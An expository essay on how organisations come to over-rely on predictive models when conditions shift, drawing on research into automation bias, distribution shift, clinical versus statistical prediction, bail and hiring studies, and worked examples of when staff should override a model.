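# Over-reliance on predictive models in organisations when conditions change

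## What over-reliance on a model is, and why changing conditions matter

Organisations use predictive models to set prices, grant loans, order stock, choose job applicants and allocate care. A predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning system that uses past data to estimate an unknown outcome, such as whether a borrower will default or how many coats a shop will sell next week. In many of these uses, a member of staff sees the estimate, or a recommendation based on it, and makes the final decision. Over-reliance means accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right.

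A model uses five years of sales data to recommend that a buyer for a chain of clothes shops order 400 long padded coats. She has eighty other product lines to get through before noon and the number looks much like last winter's, so she clicks "approve". She has made a good decision quickly if shoppers still want long padded coats, but if they now prefer short wool jackets, the chain will be marking down coats in February. Shop assistants may already have seen customers try the coats on and put them back, but the sales data don't record that. Such observations are frontline knowledge, meaning what staff close to customers, goods or places know and the model's data leave out.

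### Automation bias and its neighbours

The early research on such clicks came from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what they called automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on that work, distinguishes two errors. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite information that contradicts it, as the buyer does if she approves the coats with the shop assistants' reports on her desk. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The buyer makes this error if she never looks at the line because a system that normally flags odd sales patterns raised no alert.

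Skitka put 80 undergraduates through a simplified flight simulation. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges never did. They still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, against 0.18 for the students without an aid, and they followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but her own means come to 59%.)

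In the same experiment, the aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, because the correct prompts more than made up for the errors. The students also underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. People can evidently follow a system too far while underestimating its accuracy, so a survey of how much staff trust a model may be a poor guide to how they use it. In a second study, Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone and found that the extra person reduced neither type of error. A second signature may therefore be a weaker check than organisations assume.

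How far this applies to the buyer is debatable. The students could check instruments that were always right, whereas she has none and will only learn how the coats sell months later. But she could in principle take an afternoon to decide, while the students had seconds to respond and were also using a joystick.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and both can lead to omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. A complacent buyer does not look at the coat line because she has eighty others to check. Giving her fewer lines might help, but it would help less if she read the shop reports and then discounted them because the model's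 number was different.

Algorithm aversion works against over-reliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ask why forecasters so often choose a human over an algorithm when research has found the algorithm more accurate. They conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants in their studies had to tie their pay to the future predictions of either an algorithm or a human forecaster. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that an influential paper on seeing an algorithm err, evidently this one, is cited as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general. Their own paper argues that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Both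 papers can be right. A buyer may defer to a model for years and then abandon it after one bad season, and could well be doing each at the wrong time.

### Four outcomes of one click

The buyer can approve a recommendation or override it (depart from it), and the recommendation can be right or wrong, so there are four possibilities. For an order quantity, somebody first has to decide how far off counts as wrong.

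| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff accept it** | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
| **Staff override it** | Under-reliance | Correct override |

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that staff override, and the false-override rate is the share of right ones they override. A good reviewer has a high catch rate and a low false-override rate. Achieving both takes more than a general willingness to trust or distrust the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

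People can get a better combined score without getting better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice that was right on 75% of trials. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw it broken down by type of input, or with explanations, or both. They responded appropriately on 61.8% of trials with the plainest display and 66.9% with the richest. The richer displays raised the score only by making people accept advice more often, which helps when most of the advice is right. Participants were no better at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

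*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which counts over-reliance only when a person first reached the right answer alone and then gave it up for wrong advice. This isolates the influence of the advice by excluding, for example, a buyer who would have ordered 400 coats without it. But it requires a record of the person's first answer, and a buyer who opens a form with the number already filled in never gives one. For most organisations, the workable definition is the broader one, accepting a wrong recommendation for any reason.

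Over-reliance can increase when conditions change, even if staff behave exactly as before. If *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate, then over-reliance makes up (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) of all decisions and under-reliance makes up *a·f*. Suppose staff catch 30% of wrong recommendations and override 5% of right ones. With a model that is right 95% of the time, 100 decisions contain 3.5 cases of over-reliance and 4.75 of under-reliance, so an observer could fairly complain that staff override the model too often. If the model's accuracy falls to 70% and staff behaviour stays the same, 100 decisions contain 21 cases of over-reliance and 3.5 of under-reliance.

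### How conditions move

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it now meets. Write *x* for the recorded facts of a case (an applicant's income and debts, a coat's cut and price) and *y* for the outcome. The joint distribution of the two splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

where P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given the facts. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which of these factors changes, and much of the technical literature does likewise.

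In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. The mix of cases is different, but a given case is as likely to lead to a given outcome as before. For example, a lender whose model was trained mostly on salaried applicants might start advertising to the self-employed. A self-employed applicant with a given record is as likely to repay as before, but the lender has little data on such applicants. A model that had P(y|x) exactly right for every case would still predict as well for these applicants. Real models are less accurate for the kinds of cases that were rare in their training data, and the lender is now receiving many of those.

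In prior probability shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose 2% of loan applications used to be fraudulent and a gang's arrival raises that to 6%, while fraudulent applications look the same as before. Consider an application of a type that is ten times as common among fraudulent applications as among honest ones. By Bayes' theorem, it had a 17% chance of being fraudulent before the gang arrived and has a 39% chance now. P(y|x) can therefore change too, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes, but the old model will still return 17%. The lender can correct this fairly easily if it knows the new share of fraud, and *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to rescale the old predictions by Bayes' theorem. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference from covariate shift "subtle", and in both the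 mix of incoming cases usually changes. The direction of cause can help distinguish them. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reserves the term prior probability shift for problems in which the outcome produces the recorded facts, as a disease produces symptoms or a fraudster produces a forged form.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so the same case now leads to a different outcome. The coat has the same cut, price and delivery week as last year's, but sells 150 instead of 400 because tastes have changed. In pure concept shift, P(x) stays the same, so a table of this season's coats looks like last season's until the sales come in. *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as generally hard to adapt to, since the relationship has changed in an unknown way. In markets, several factors can also change at once. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*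 (2023) studies concept shift only where P(x) stays constant, on the ground that the problem becomes "essentially unlearnable" when everything changes together. Zillow Offers, which bought houses based on forecast prices and shut down after the forecasts missed, could not rely on P(x) staying constant.

A model's reported confidence can stay high under any of these shifts because it, too, is calculated from *x* and the old data. A pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so the model gives the same forecast with the same margin of error, which describes how far it missed in the past. After a prior probability shift, every score still reflects the old share of fraud. Under covariate shift, some methods widen their margins when a case lies far from anything in the training data, which can serve as a warning. Others report more certainty for such cases. Logistic regression, a standard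 method in lending, pushes its probabilities closer to 0 or 1 the further a case lies from the boundary between predicted payers and defaulters, whether or not the lender has had similar customers.

### Whose decision the signature records

The order for the coats carries the buyer's name, which does not settle who decided. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their economic model a superior holds the right to decide and a subordinate proposes a project. By spending effort, the superior learns with probability E what the possible projects would yield, and the subordinate learns it with probability e. If she is informed she picks her best project, worth B to her. If only he is informed, she approves his proposal, which is worth αB to her on average;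 α, which is at most 1, measures how well his choice suits her. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of informing herself. An uninformed superior does best to rubber-stamp, because a project she picked blind could be much worse. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority. Overload and urgency make this more common, as both leave her less time to learn.

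Aghion and Tirole's algebra for a superior and a human subordinate also fits well when a predictive model takes the subordinate's place. The superior checks up to the point where the value of a little more checking, (1 − αe)B, equals its marginal cost. The model always has a proposal, so e, the probability of having one, is close to 1. If its proposals capture 95% of the best achievable profit (α = 0.95), further checking is worth 5% of B, and a buyer who checks very little is behaving sensibly. If customers' tastes change and α drops to 0.70, further checking is worth six times as much, but she has no reason to do more of it until she learns that α has dropped. The analogy fails in one respect. A human subordinate who expects to get his way works harder to find good projects, which partly compensates the superior for her loss of control, but a predictive model's output doesn't depend on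 this incentive.

### What automation leaves people to do

Even a buyer who knows that something has changed may lack the skill to respond. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in process plants and on flight decks. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks, including taking over when conditions are abnormal. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but the operator has less than before because skills decay without use. People develop knowledge of how a process behaves only through use and feedback, and they recall it readily only if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Similarly, a buyer who has approved forecasts for ten years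 has had little practice at making one, and her junior colleague may never have made one.

Having people monitor the system does not solve the problem. Bainbridge observed that people do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She also called the task impossible in a more basic sense, because the organisation installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator, then asked the operator to judge whether those decisions were acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a failure as it develops, by compensating for each small deviation until it no longer can. The equivalent in a shop might be software that trims the price of a slow-selling coat each week, so that unit sales hold up while demand falls.

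Bainbridge argued from examples, without measurements of her own, and was thinking of emergencies that unfold in seconds or minutes. She granted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A buyer with a month before the order closes has that advantage, but the extra time does not replace the lost practice. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training the people who stand by.

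## Deciding whether the model or the person has the last word

An organisation that doubts whether its staff can check a model could let the model's recommendation stand, or it could leave the decision with staff and give them the model's estimate as one more piece of information. Psychologists and economists have compared people with formulas for seventy years. Most of their results favour the formula, but most also come from settings where little was changing.

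### The record of formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl began the modern argument in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about making predictions from a file of facts about a person. Grove and Meehl (1996) describe two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a judgment. The mechanical method uses an equation or other fixed procedure. About 20 comparisons of the two existed when Meehl wrote his book, and the experts' predictions were hardly ever more accurate.

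In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' judgement. Mechanical prediction did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In roughly half, the two were about equally accurate. In a 1996 preface to his book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share of studies favouring clinicians at no more than 5%. Even when the two are equally accurate, the equation has an advantage because it costs much less to run.

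In these comparisons, researchers typically build a formula from past cases and test it on other, similar cases. This is a fair test of whether the formula or the person combines facts better. It can't show how well the formula would work after the link between facts and outcomes had changed, because the researchers have usually picked a setting where that link has stayed the same.

The best-known modern comparison of human and algorithmic decisions is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done, so a researcher can't simply check the algorithm's choices against events. One of their solutions relies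 on cases reaching judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until as many defendants were in jail as under a stricter judge. They could then compare crime among those still free under the algorithm with crime among those the stricter judge had released.

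In one policy simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These are large gains, but the judges had never seen the algorithm's predictions, so the simulation compares a judge working alone with an algorithm working alone. The training and test cases also came from one city over the same few years.

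### Hiring managers who overrode the test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studies fifteen firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on answers that had predicted performance in the past. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whom they liked. The firms cared a good deal about how soon people left, because the median worker stayed for only 99 days, several weeks of which might be paid training.

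The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could estimate its effect. Workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer. The researchers then looked at 91,000 hires by 445 managers to see whether those who went against the test did better or worse. They counted one exception for each pair of a hired applicant and a higher-rated applicant who went unhired, then divided the total by the largest number possible in that pool. Suppose four greens and two yellows, the lower rating, apply for two jobs and the manager hires one of each. She has hired a yellow while three greens went unhired, which makes three exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made eight, so her exception rate is 3/8. The average rate in the data was 22%.

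A simple model shows why the rate is informative. Let *q* be an applicant's value to the firm and *b* whatever else makes the manager like him, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression from the interview. The manager hires to maximise

(1 − k)·q + k·b

where *k* runs from 0 for an unbiased manager to 1 for one who pays no attention to the firm's interest. She also has a private, imperfect signal of *q*. Both bias and good private information make her depart from the test more often. But with *k* at 0 she departs only when she has learned something useful, so unbiased managers who make more exceptions should end up with better hires.

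Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires. Each standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate was associated with 6% to 7% shorter job tenure, even among managers at the same location. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers were at the 10th percentile for exceptions than at one whose managers were at the 90th.

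Some of these exceptions may not have been the manager's choice. The data do not record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow after every green had turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. This is less likely in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, and the result held there too. The study also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants from the same pool who were passed over and hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows, and the estimate for yellows was noisy. In the six firms that supplied figures on output per hour, the study found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster work.

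The study provides little evidence about a test that has stopped working. Higher-rated workers stayed longer in every type of location studied, so the managers were overriding a test that still predicted how long people would stay. The 6% to 7% figure is also an average over the whole period, so it would hide any occasional months in which exceptions led to better results. Hoffman and colleagues add that a manager's private impressions may be more useful where the work is complex, and that these managers generally did not supervise the people they had hired. The managers therefore had little chance to find out when they were wrong.

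### Broken legs

Meehl supplied the standard example of when to ignore a formula. A formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula does not take into account, can confidently predict that he won't. The encyclopedia entry *Paul E. Meehl* explains that the broken leg is such a good cue because it is an objective fact that can be established with high accuracy and is closely tied to staying at home. Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have such clear evidence, and so can rarely if ever justify setting aside a valid formula.

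The clothes buyer has a much weaker reason to overrule the model than in the broken-leg example. Her reports say that customers are trying on coats and putting them back, but customers do that every winter, and unless somebody counted last year, she can't tell whether they are doing it more. A notice that the council will close the street outside her largest branch for all of November would be much closer in strength to the broken leg.

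In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated how many people can tell when to override a model. They studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and often overrode it. The study compared each judge's rate of pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) with the rate the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. Of the judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin.

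The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had similar experience to their colleagues and overrode it about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. The evidence on what set them apart is only suggestive, but they may have used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence on release. An organisation that gives everyone the same right to override therefore gets overrides from a few people who have useful extra information and from many who are reacting to a recent bad case.

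In Meehl's broken-leg example, the missing fact affects one man, and the formula stays right about everyone else. But if shoppers turn against long coats, a clothing buyer gets dozens of wrong recommendations, all for the same reason. A cue that would rarely have justified an override last year now justifies one on every long coat she stocks. Meehl's claim that good cues are rare therefore depends on conditions being fairly stable.

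### Hayek's man on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central planning of whole economies, the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek claimed that "economic problems arise always and only in consequence of change". If things went on as expected, nobody would need a new plan. When they don't, good decisions depend on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle, who has surplus stock, or which tramp steamer is about to sail half empty. Hayek argued that this knowledge is scattered among people across the economy, who can use it only if they make the decisions that depend on it or take an active part in them.

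Hayek argued that a central authority could not simply collect all local knowledge, because compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in place or quality. When a decision depends on those differences, a planner who works from statistics has to leave it to the "man on the spot".

Hayek argued from examples and measured nothing. Some of the knowledge he described is now in databases, so a retailer's stock system records the surplus in the Leeds warehouse, but it still doesn't record why customers are putting the coats back. A more serious problem with citing him in favour of overrides is that his man on the spot has to answer for the result. The shipper who misjudges the half-empty steamer loses money, whereas the hiring managers in the fifteen firms had discretion but little feedback on their decisions.

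It is also unclear who Hayek's "man on the spot" is. Hayek thought local knowledge was not enough, because people also need to know how their circumstances fit into everyone else's, and in a market they learn this from prices. A buyer at head office who approves eighty lines in a morning seems more like one of Hayek's central planners. The shop assistants have the local knowledge, so letting the buyer override the model makes use of that knowledge only once it reaches her.

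### A retailer's orders

Neither literature settles who should have the last word at a particular firm, because that depends on how often conditions change and how well staff tell good recommendations from bad. At a hypothetical retailer, for example, the model gets 10% of orders wrong in ordinary weeks and 40% wrong in shifted weeks, when tastes have moved away from the training data. Buyers working without the model get 20% wrong in both kinds of week.

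Now suppose that buyers see the model's orders and can override them. They correct 30% of the wrong orders (the catch rate) and spoil 5% of the right ones (the false-override rate). In an ordinary week, 10% of the model's orders are wrong. The buyers miss 70% of these, or 7% of all orders, and spoil 5% of the other 90%, or 4.5% of all orders. The total error rate is 11.5%, slightly worse than the model's 10% alone. In a shifted week, when 40% of the model's orders are wrong, the buyers miss errors in 28% of all orders and spoil another 3%. The total is then 31%, much better than the model alone.

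The right to override therefore costs 1.5 percentage points in an ordinary week and saves 9 in a shifted one. If *p* is the share of weeks that are shifted, it pays when

9p > 1.5(1 − p)

that is, when more than one week in seven is shifted. The table assumes that only 5% are. It includes two further arrangements: one in which buyers may override only after an alarm has gone off, and one in which they have grown more deferential.

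| Who decides | Errors in ordinary weeks | Errors in shifted weeks | Average, 5% of weeks shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10% | 40% | 11.5% |
| Buyers alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Buyers may always override | 11.5% | 31% | 12.5% |
| Buyers may override after an alarm | 10.2% | 32.8% | 11.3% |
| Deferential buyers may always override | 10.8% | 37.2% | 12.1% |

The alarm is a statistical check that goes off in 80% of shifted weeks and 10% of ordinary ones. Letting a person override the model only when the alarm goes off gives the lowest average error rate, but it prevents only two wrong orders per thousand compared with the model alone. Ordinary weeks are so much more common that about 70% of alarms are false. A retailer would install the alarm mainly for the shifted weeks, when it cuts the error rate from 40% to 32.8%.

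In shifted weeks, buyers who may override the model do much worse (31%) than the same buyers working without it (20%). They could get most of these orders right by themselves, but they accept 70% of the model's mistakes when they see its number. This may be partly because people put less effort into a decision when they already have a model's recommendation.

The last row shows what happens if the buyers rely on the model more, and their catch rate falls to 10% and their false-override rate to 2%. In ordinary weeks errors drop from 11.5% to 10.8%, and a manager reading the monthly figures would reasonably conclude that the buyers had learned to leave a good model alone. The yearly average also improves, from 12.5% to 12.1%. In shifted weeks, however, errors rise from 31% to 37.2%, or 62 more bad orders in every thousand. Relying more on the model increases errors overall once more than about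 one week in ten is shifted, but below that share the retailer's overall results improve.

The example treats all errors as equally costly, but a season of unsold coats may cost far more than a few ordinary misjudgements. If errors in shifted weeks cost twice as much, the threshold for overriding the model falls from one shifted week in seven to one in thirteen. The example also assumes that overriding a wrong order always corrects it, but buyers who get 20% of orders wrong by themselves will presumably get some of those corrections wrong too. If only 80% of those corrections are right, the threshold rises from one week in seven to nearly one in four.

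A follower of Hayek might object that buyers should catch more of the model's wrong orders in shifted weeks, when what shop staff know is most useful. But with 5% of weeks shifted and everything else as before, the catch rate in those weeks would have to be much higher, at about 79%, for a permanent right to override to beat the model alone.

### Moving authority as evidence accumulates

The retailer can change who decides from week to week. On the numbers above, with all errors equally costly, the best choice depends on the chance that the current week is shifted. The model should decide alone if that chance is below 14%. Buyers should be able to override it between 14% and 44%, and should order without it above 44%. An alarm raises the chance from 5% to about 30%, so the retailer should then let buyers override the model but not switch it off.

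Bayes' theorem lets the retailer update the chance from the model's recent errors as well. Say it starts at 5% and looks at ten orders whose results are in. Each wrong order is four times as likely in a shifted period as in an ordinary one (40% against 10%), and each right order is two-thirds as likely (60% against 90%). With *n* wrong orders out of ten, the odds that conditions have shifted become

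(5/95) × 4ⁿ × (2/3)¹⁰⁻ⁿ

After two wrong orders, the chance is still 3%, and the model's decisions remain final. After three, it rises to 16%, and the buyers may override the model. After four, it rises to 54%, and the buyers take over.

A difference of two orders can decide between full authority and none, which is unsettling, and the calculation overstates the strength of the evidence. It treats the ten orders as independent, but if all of them were for long coats, they are closer to one observation. It also relies on the shift lasting, but coat results arrive months after the order, when tastes may have changed again.

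Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a more gradual version. He has large language models and similar systems in mind, chiefly in finance, but his rule would work with any source of recommendations. At each step the organisation has the system's recommendation and another from a reference process that it has validated independently. It acts on a weighted average of the two:

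action = w × (system's recommendation) + (1 − w) × (reference recommendation)

When the weight *w* is 1, the organisation follows the model's recommendation, and when *w* is 0, it uses the reference. If the model recommends 400 coats and the reference is 150, a weight of 0.6 gives an order for 300. The method suits quantities better than bail or hiring, where the decision is yes or no.

Dixon treats the choice of *w* as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when the true state of the world is hidden and must be inferred from noisy signals. The organisation updates its beliefs about that state by Bayes' theorem, then chooses a weight based on those beliefs, the system's validation record and a measure of how uncertain and consequential the decision is. Dixon includes the system's reported confidence separately and does not count it as a reason for trust. He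 tests whether the policy remains stable when the reported confidence changes but the evidence does not. This is a sensible precaution because a model can remain confident after a shift.

Dixon compared the policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight, a confidence threshold and "Bayesian shrinkage", which pulls the decision back towards the reference. His policy scored highest when the system was fragile, improving or good, and shrinkage scored highest when it was persistently poor. His policy's success is not very surprising, because he scored all six on "governance utility", the objective his policy is designed to maximise. He claims only that its investment performance remains competitive.

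His tests used synthetic data and a replay of past markets, and involved no staff. An organisation using the rule would also need a reference process that still works after conditions change. A second formula fitted to the same old sales data would fail along with the first. Buyers can serve as the reference only if they still produce their own figure before they see the model's.

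## Recognising how an organisation comes to defer

A firm can ask its buyers to enter their own forecast before they see the model's, and find two years later that most of them enter the model's recommendation from the previous week. Usually nobody decided this. Staff may have started treating the model's output as the only evidence that counts, or stopped checking it because checking is so rarely worth the effort, or the software may offer them no alternative. Managers can also encourage this deference through the targets they set and how they assign blame.

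### Pretending to use the model

Pachidi, Berends and colleagues (2020), in *Make way for the algorithms*, studied the sales department of a large telecoms company for two years. Its 100 account managers sold to other businesses. They knew their clients well, taking them to lunch and sporting events and keeping track of their families. The company then brought in data scientists, who knew little about selling, to predict customers' needs from large sets of past data. Pachidi and Huysman (2024), in *Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists*, describe how the two groups clashed over what kind of information mattered, which kept them from combining what they knew.

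The account managers said they were using the models to find sales opportunities but largely carried on as before, which the researchers call "symbolic conformity". The data scientists responded with "symbolic advocacy", hiding how little the account managers used the models and telling management that the new approach was a great success. The two pretences supported each other, and management concluded that the models worked and adopted them fully. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020) reports that the account managers eventually lost their jobs.

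Pachidi and colleagues explain this outcome as a change in the department's "regime of knowing", which is what is worth knowing, how people find it out, and who has the authority to decide these things. Before the change, a good account manager knew a client was unhappy because the client had told him over lunch. Afterwards, the department relied on predictions from past data. A firm that makes this change loses much of its frontline knowledge, and it will need that knowledge most when customers start to behave differently.

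The study shows that management had no good evidence of whether the models predicted well or badly, because the account managers were ignoring the models when they made the sales. Pretence doesn't always end this way. The thesis *Human Resource Analytics and HR Practice* examines why analytics gained symbolic legitimacy in personnel work but remained only loosely connected to staff's daily work.

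At the Dutch police, a similar gap between official and actual use gave people more influence. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) reports 31 months of fieldwork on the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which predicted where and when crimes such as burglary were likely. It used 47 variables for each small square of the map, from the average house price to the time since the last burglary. Police managers did not work with CAS directly, and one told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." They left it to the intelligence officers, low-status back-office staff who had previously looked things up in police databases.

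At first these officers copied out every prediction, which meant choosing from a menu 168 times for each weekly overview. The managers had little use for the long lists and wanted to know the likely causes. When the officers asked the data scientists what the predictions were based on, they were sent a list of variables, which didn't explain why any particular square had turned red. They began to add information from patrol officers and police records about door locks, street lighting and known suspects, and eventually replaced the predictions with their own analysis. "We don't refer to CAS anymore," one of them said. By her account, managers now always followed the officers' recommendations, and people on the police side still credited the system with giving direction to their work. Some of the apparent deference to an algorithm was therefore deference to colleagues. We can't tell from the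 fieldwork whether those colleagues predicted burglaries any better.

In both organisations, the official account overstated how much people used the model. A likely reason the outcomes differed is that the telecoms company's data scientists reported to management. The police data scientists worked in another building and rarely spoke to the managers, who heard from the intelligence officers instead.

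Usage statistics would probably not have revealed either case. An outsider can learn more by picking a dozen recent decisions and asking the people who made them to show what they looked at. The outsider should also ask why management believes in the model, and be wary if the answer consists of adoption figures and success stories from the team that built it. A later symptom is that people in meetings accept a model's score without support but expect a chart to back up "the client told me".

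### When checking stops paying

People who use a model in good faith may still stop checking it, because a better model makes each check less likely to find a problem. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) analyse this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, which is about formal and real authority. In their model, an employer chooses whether a person or an AI has the final say. The AI's choices suit the employer better, but the employer may also want the person to find out what the options would yield. Someone who expects the AI to decide has little reason to do that, so the employer may leave the decision with the person, or even invest less in making the AI reliable.

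Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, works out a version for recruiters. A candidate is either good or not, with probability *p* of being good, and the AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to score high and the others low, and a number *a* measures how well the scores separate them. At *a* = 1 the scores are pure noise. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a candidate with score *s* is good is

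p·sᵃ⁻¹ / [p·sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − p)·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹]

The recruiter can rely on this figure or spend effort *C* to find out for certain. If a correct decision is worth 1 to her, she checks only when the chance lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. With a more precise AI, more of the chances are near 0 or 1, so she checks fewer candidates.

The table shows this for the case where half the candidates are good and *C* = 0.2. The last column adds a severe concept shift, in which the AI's scores have the same spread as before but are no longer related to who is good, and the recruiter hasn't noticed.

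| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates decided without a check | Errors in stable conditions | Errors after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 10% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 75% | 40% | 4.0% | 20% |
| 88% | 74% | 3.7% | 37% |
| 97% | 94% | 1.2% | 47% |

In stable conditions, improving the AI from 65% to 75% accuracy makes the joint decisions worse, because the recruiter cuts back on checking faster than the AI improves. As the AI improves further, the decisions eventually get better again. The 97% system produces the fewest errors and saves nearly all the effort of checking, so an organisation that expected no change would be right to choose it, but it also does worst after the shift. The example exaggerates by assuming that a check always finds the truth. Dell'Acqua notes that less perfect checking would change the shape of the curve but not remove the tension between the AI's accuracy and the recruiter's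 effort.

He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. He built the applications from OECD survey data that included each person's measured mathematical ability, and asked the recruiters to judge only that ability so he could score every decision against a known answer. He randomly assigned recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and they knew which kind they had.

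Recruiters with better AI assessed applications less accurately than those with weaker AI. The second group spent longer on each application, made more effort and were less likely to choose the recommended candidate automatically. They also got better at working with the AI. These results came mainly from experienced recruiters, who could improve on weak advice by thinking for themselves.

However, inattention can't be the whole explanation. Anyone who accepted everything a perfect AI recommended would have made no mistakes, so experienced recruiters who used that AI did worse by acting independently and relying on it too little. Dell'Acqua also cites work by Glaeser and colleagues (2021) on restaurant inspections, where using an algorithm helped but a more sophisticated one brought no further benefit. That fits his account, though it doesn't show that inspectors had stopped paying attention.

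The fall in effort can be sudden, as Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker chooses the probability *d* of handing a task to the AI, and how much effort *s* to put into checking the result. Her chance of success is

(1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

where p_w and p_a are the chances that the worker and the AI get the task right, and φ(s) is the chance that her checking finds an error the AI has made. For any given amount of checking, her payoff rises or falls in a straight line with *d*, so she does best by delegating either everything or nothing.

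In the paper's illustrative numbers, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to her and 26 to her employer. Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss worth 1.4 to her and 2.6 to her employer. If doing a task herself takes effort worth 1.3, she does every task. If the effort is worth 1.5 and she is poor at finding the AI's errors, she delegates every task and checks none, and her employer loses far more than it gains from her lighter workload. She does this even though she knows exactly how good the AI is and shows no automation bias. A colleague who was better at finding errors might improve her own results with the same AI.

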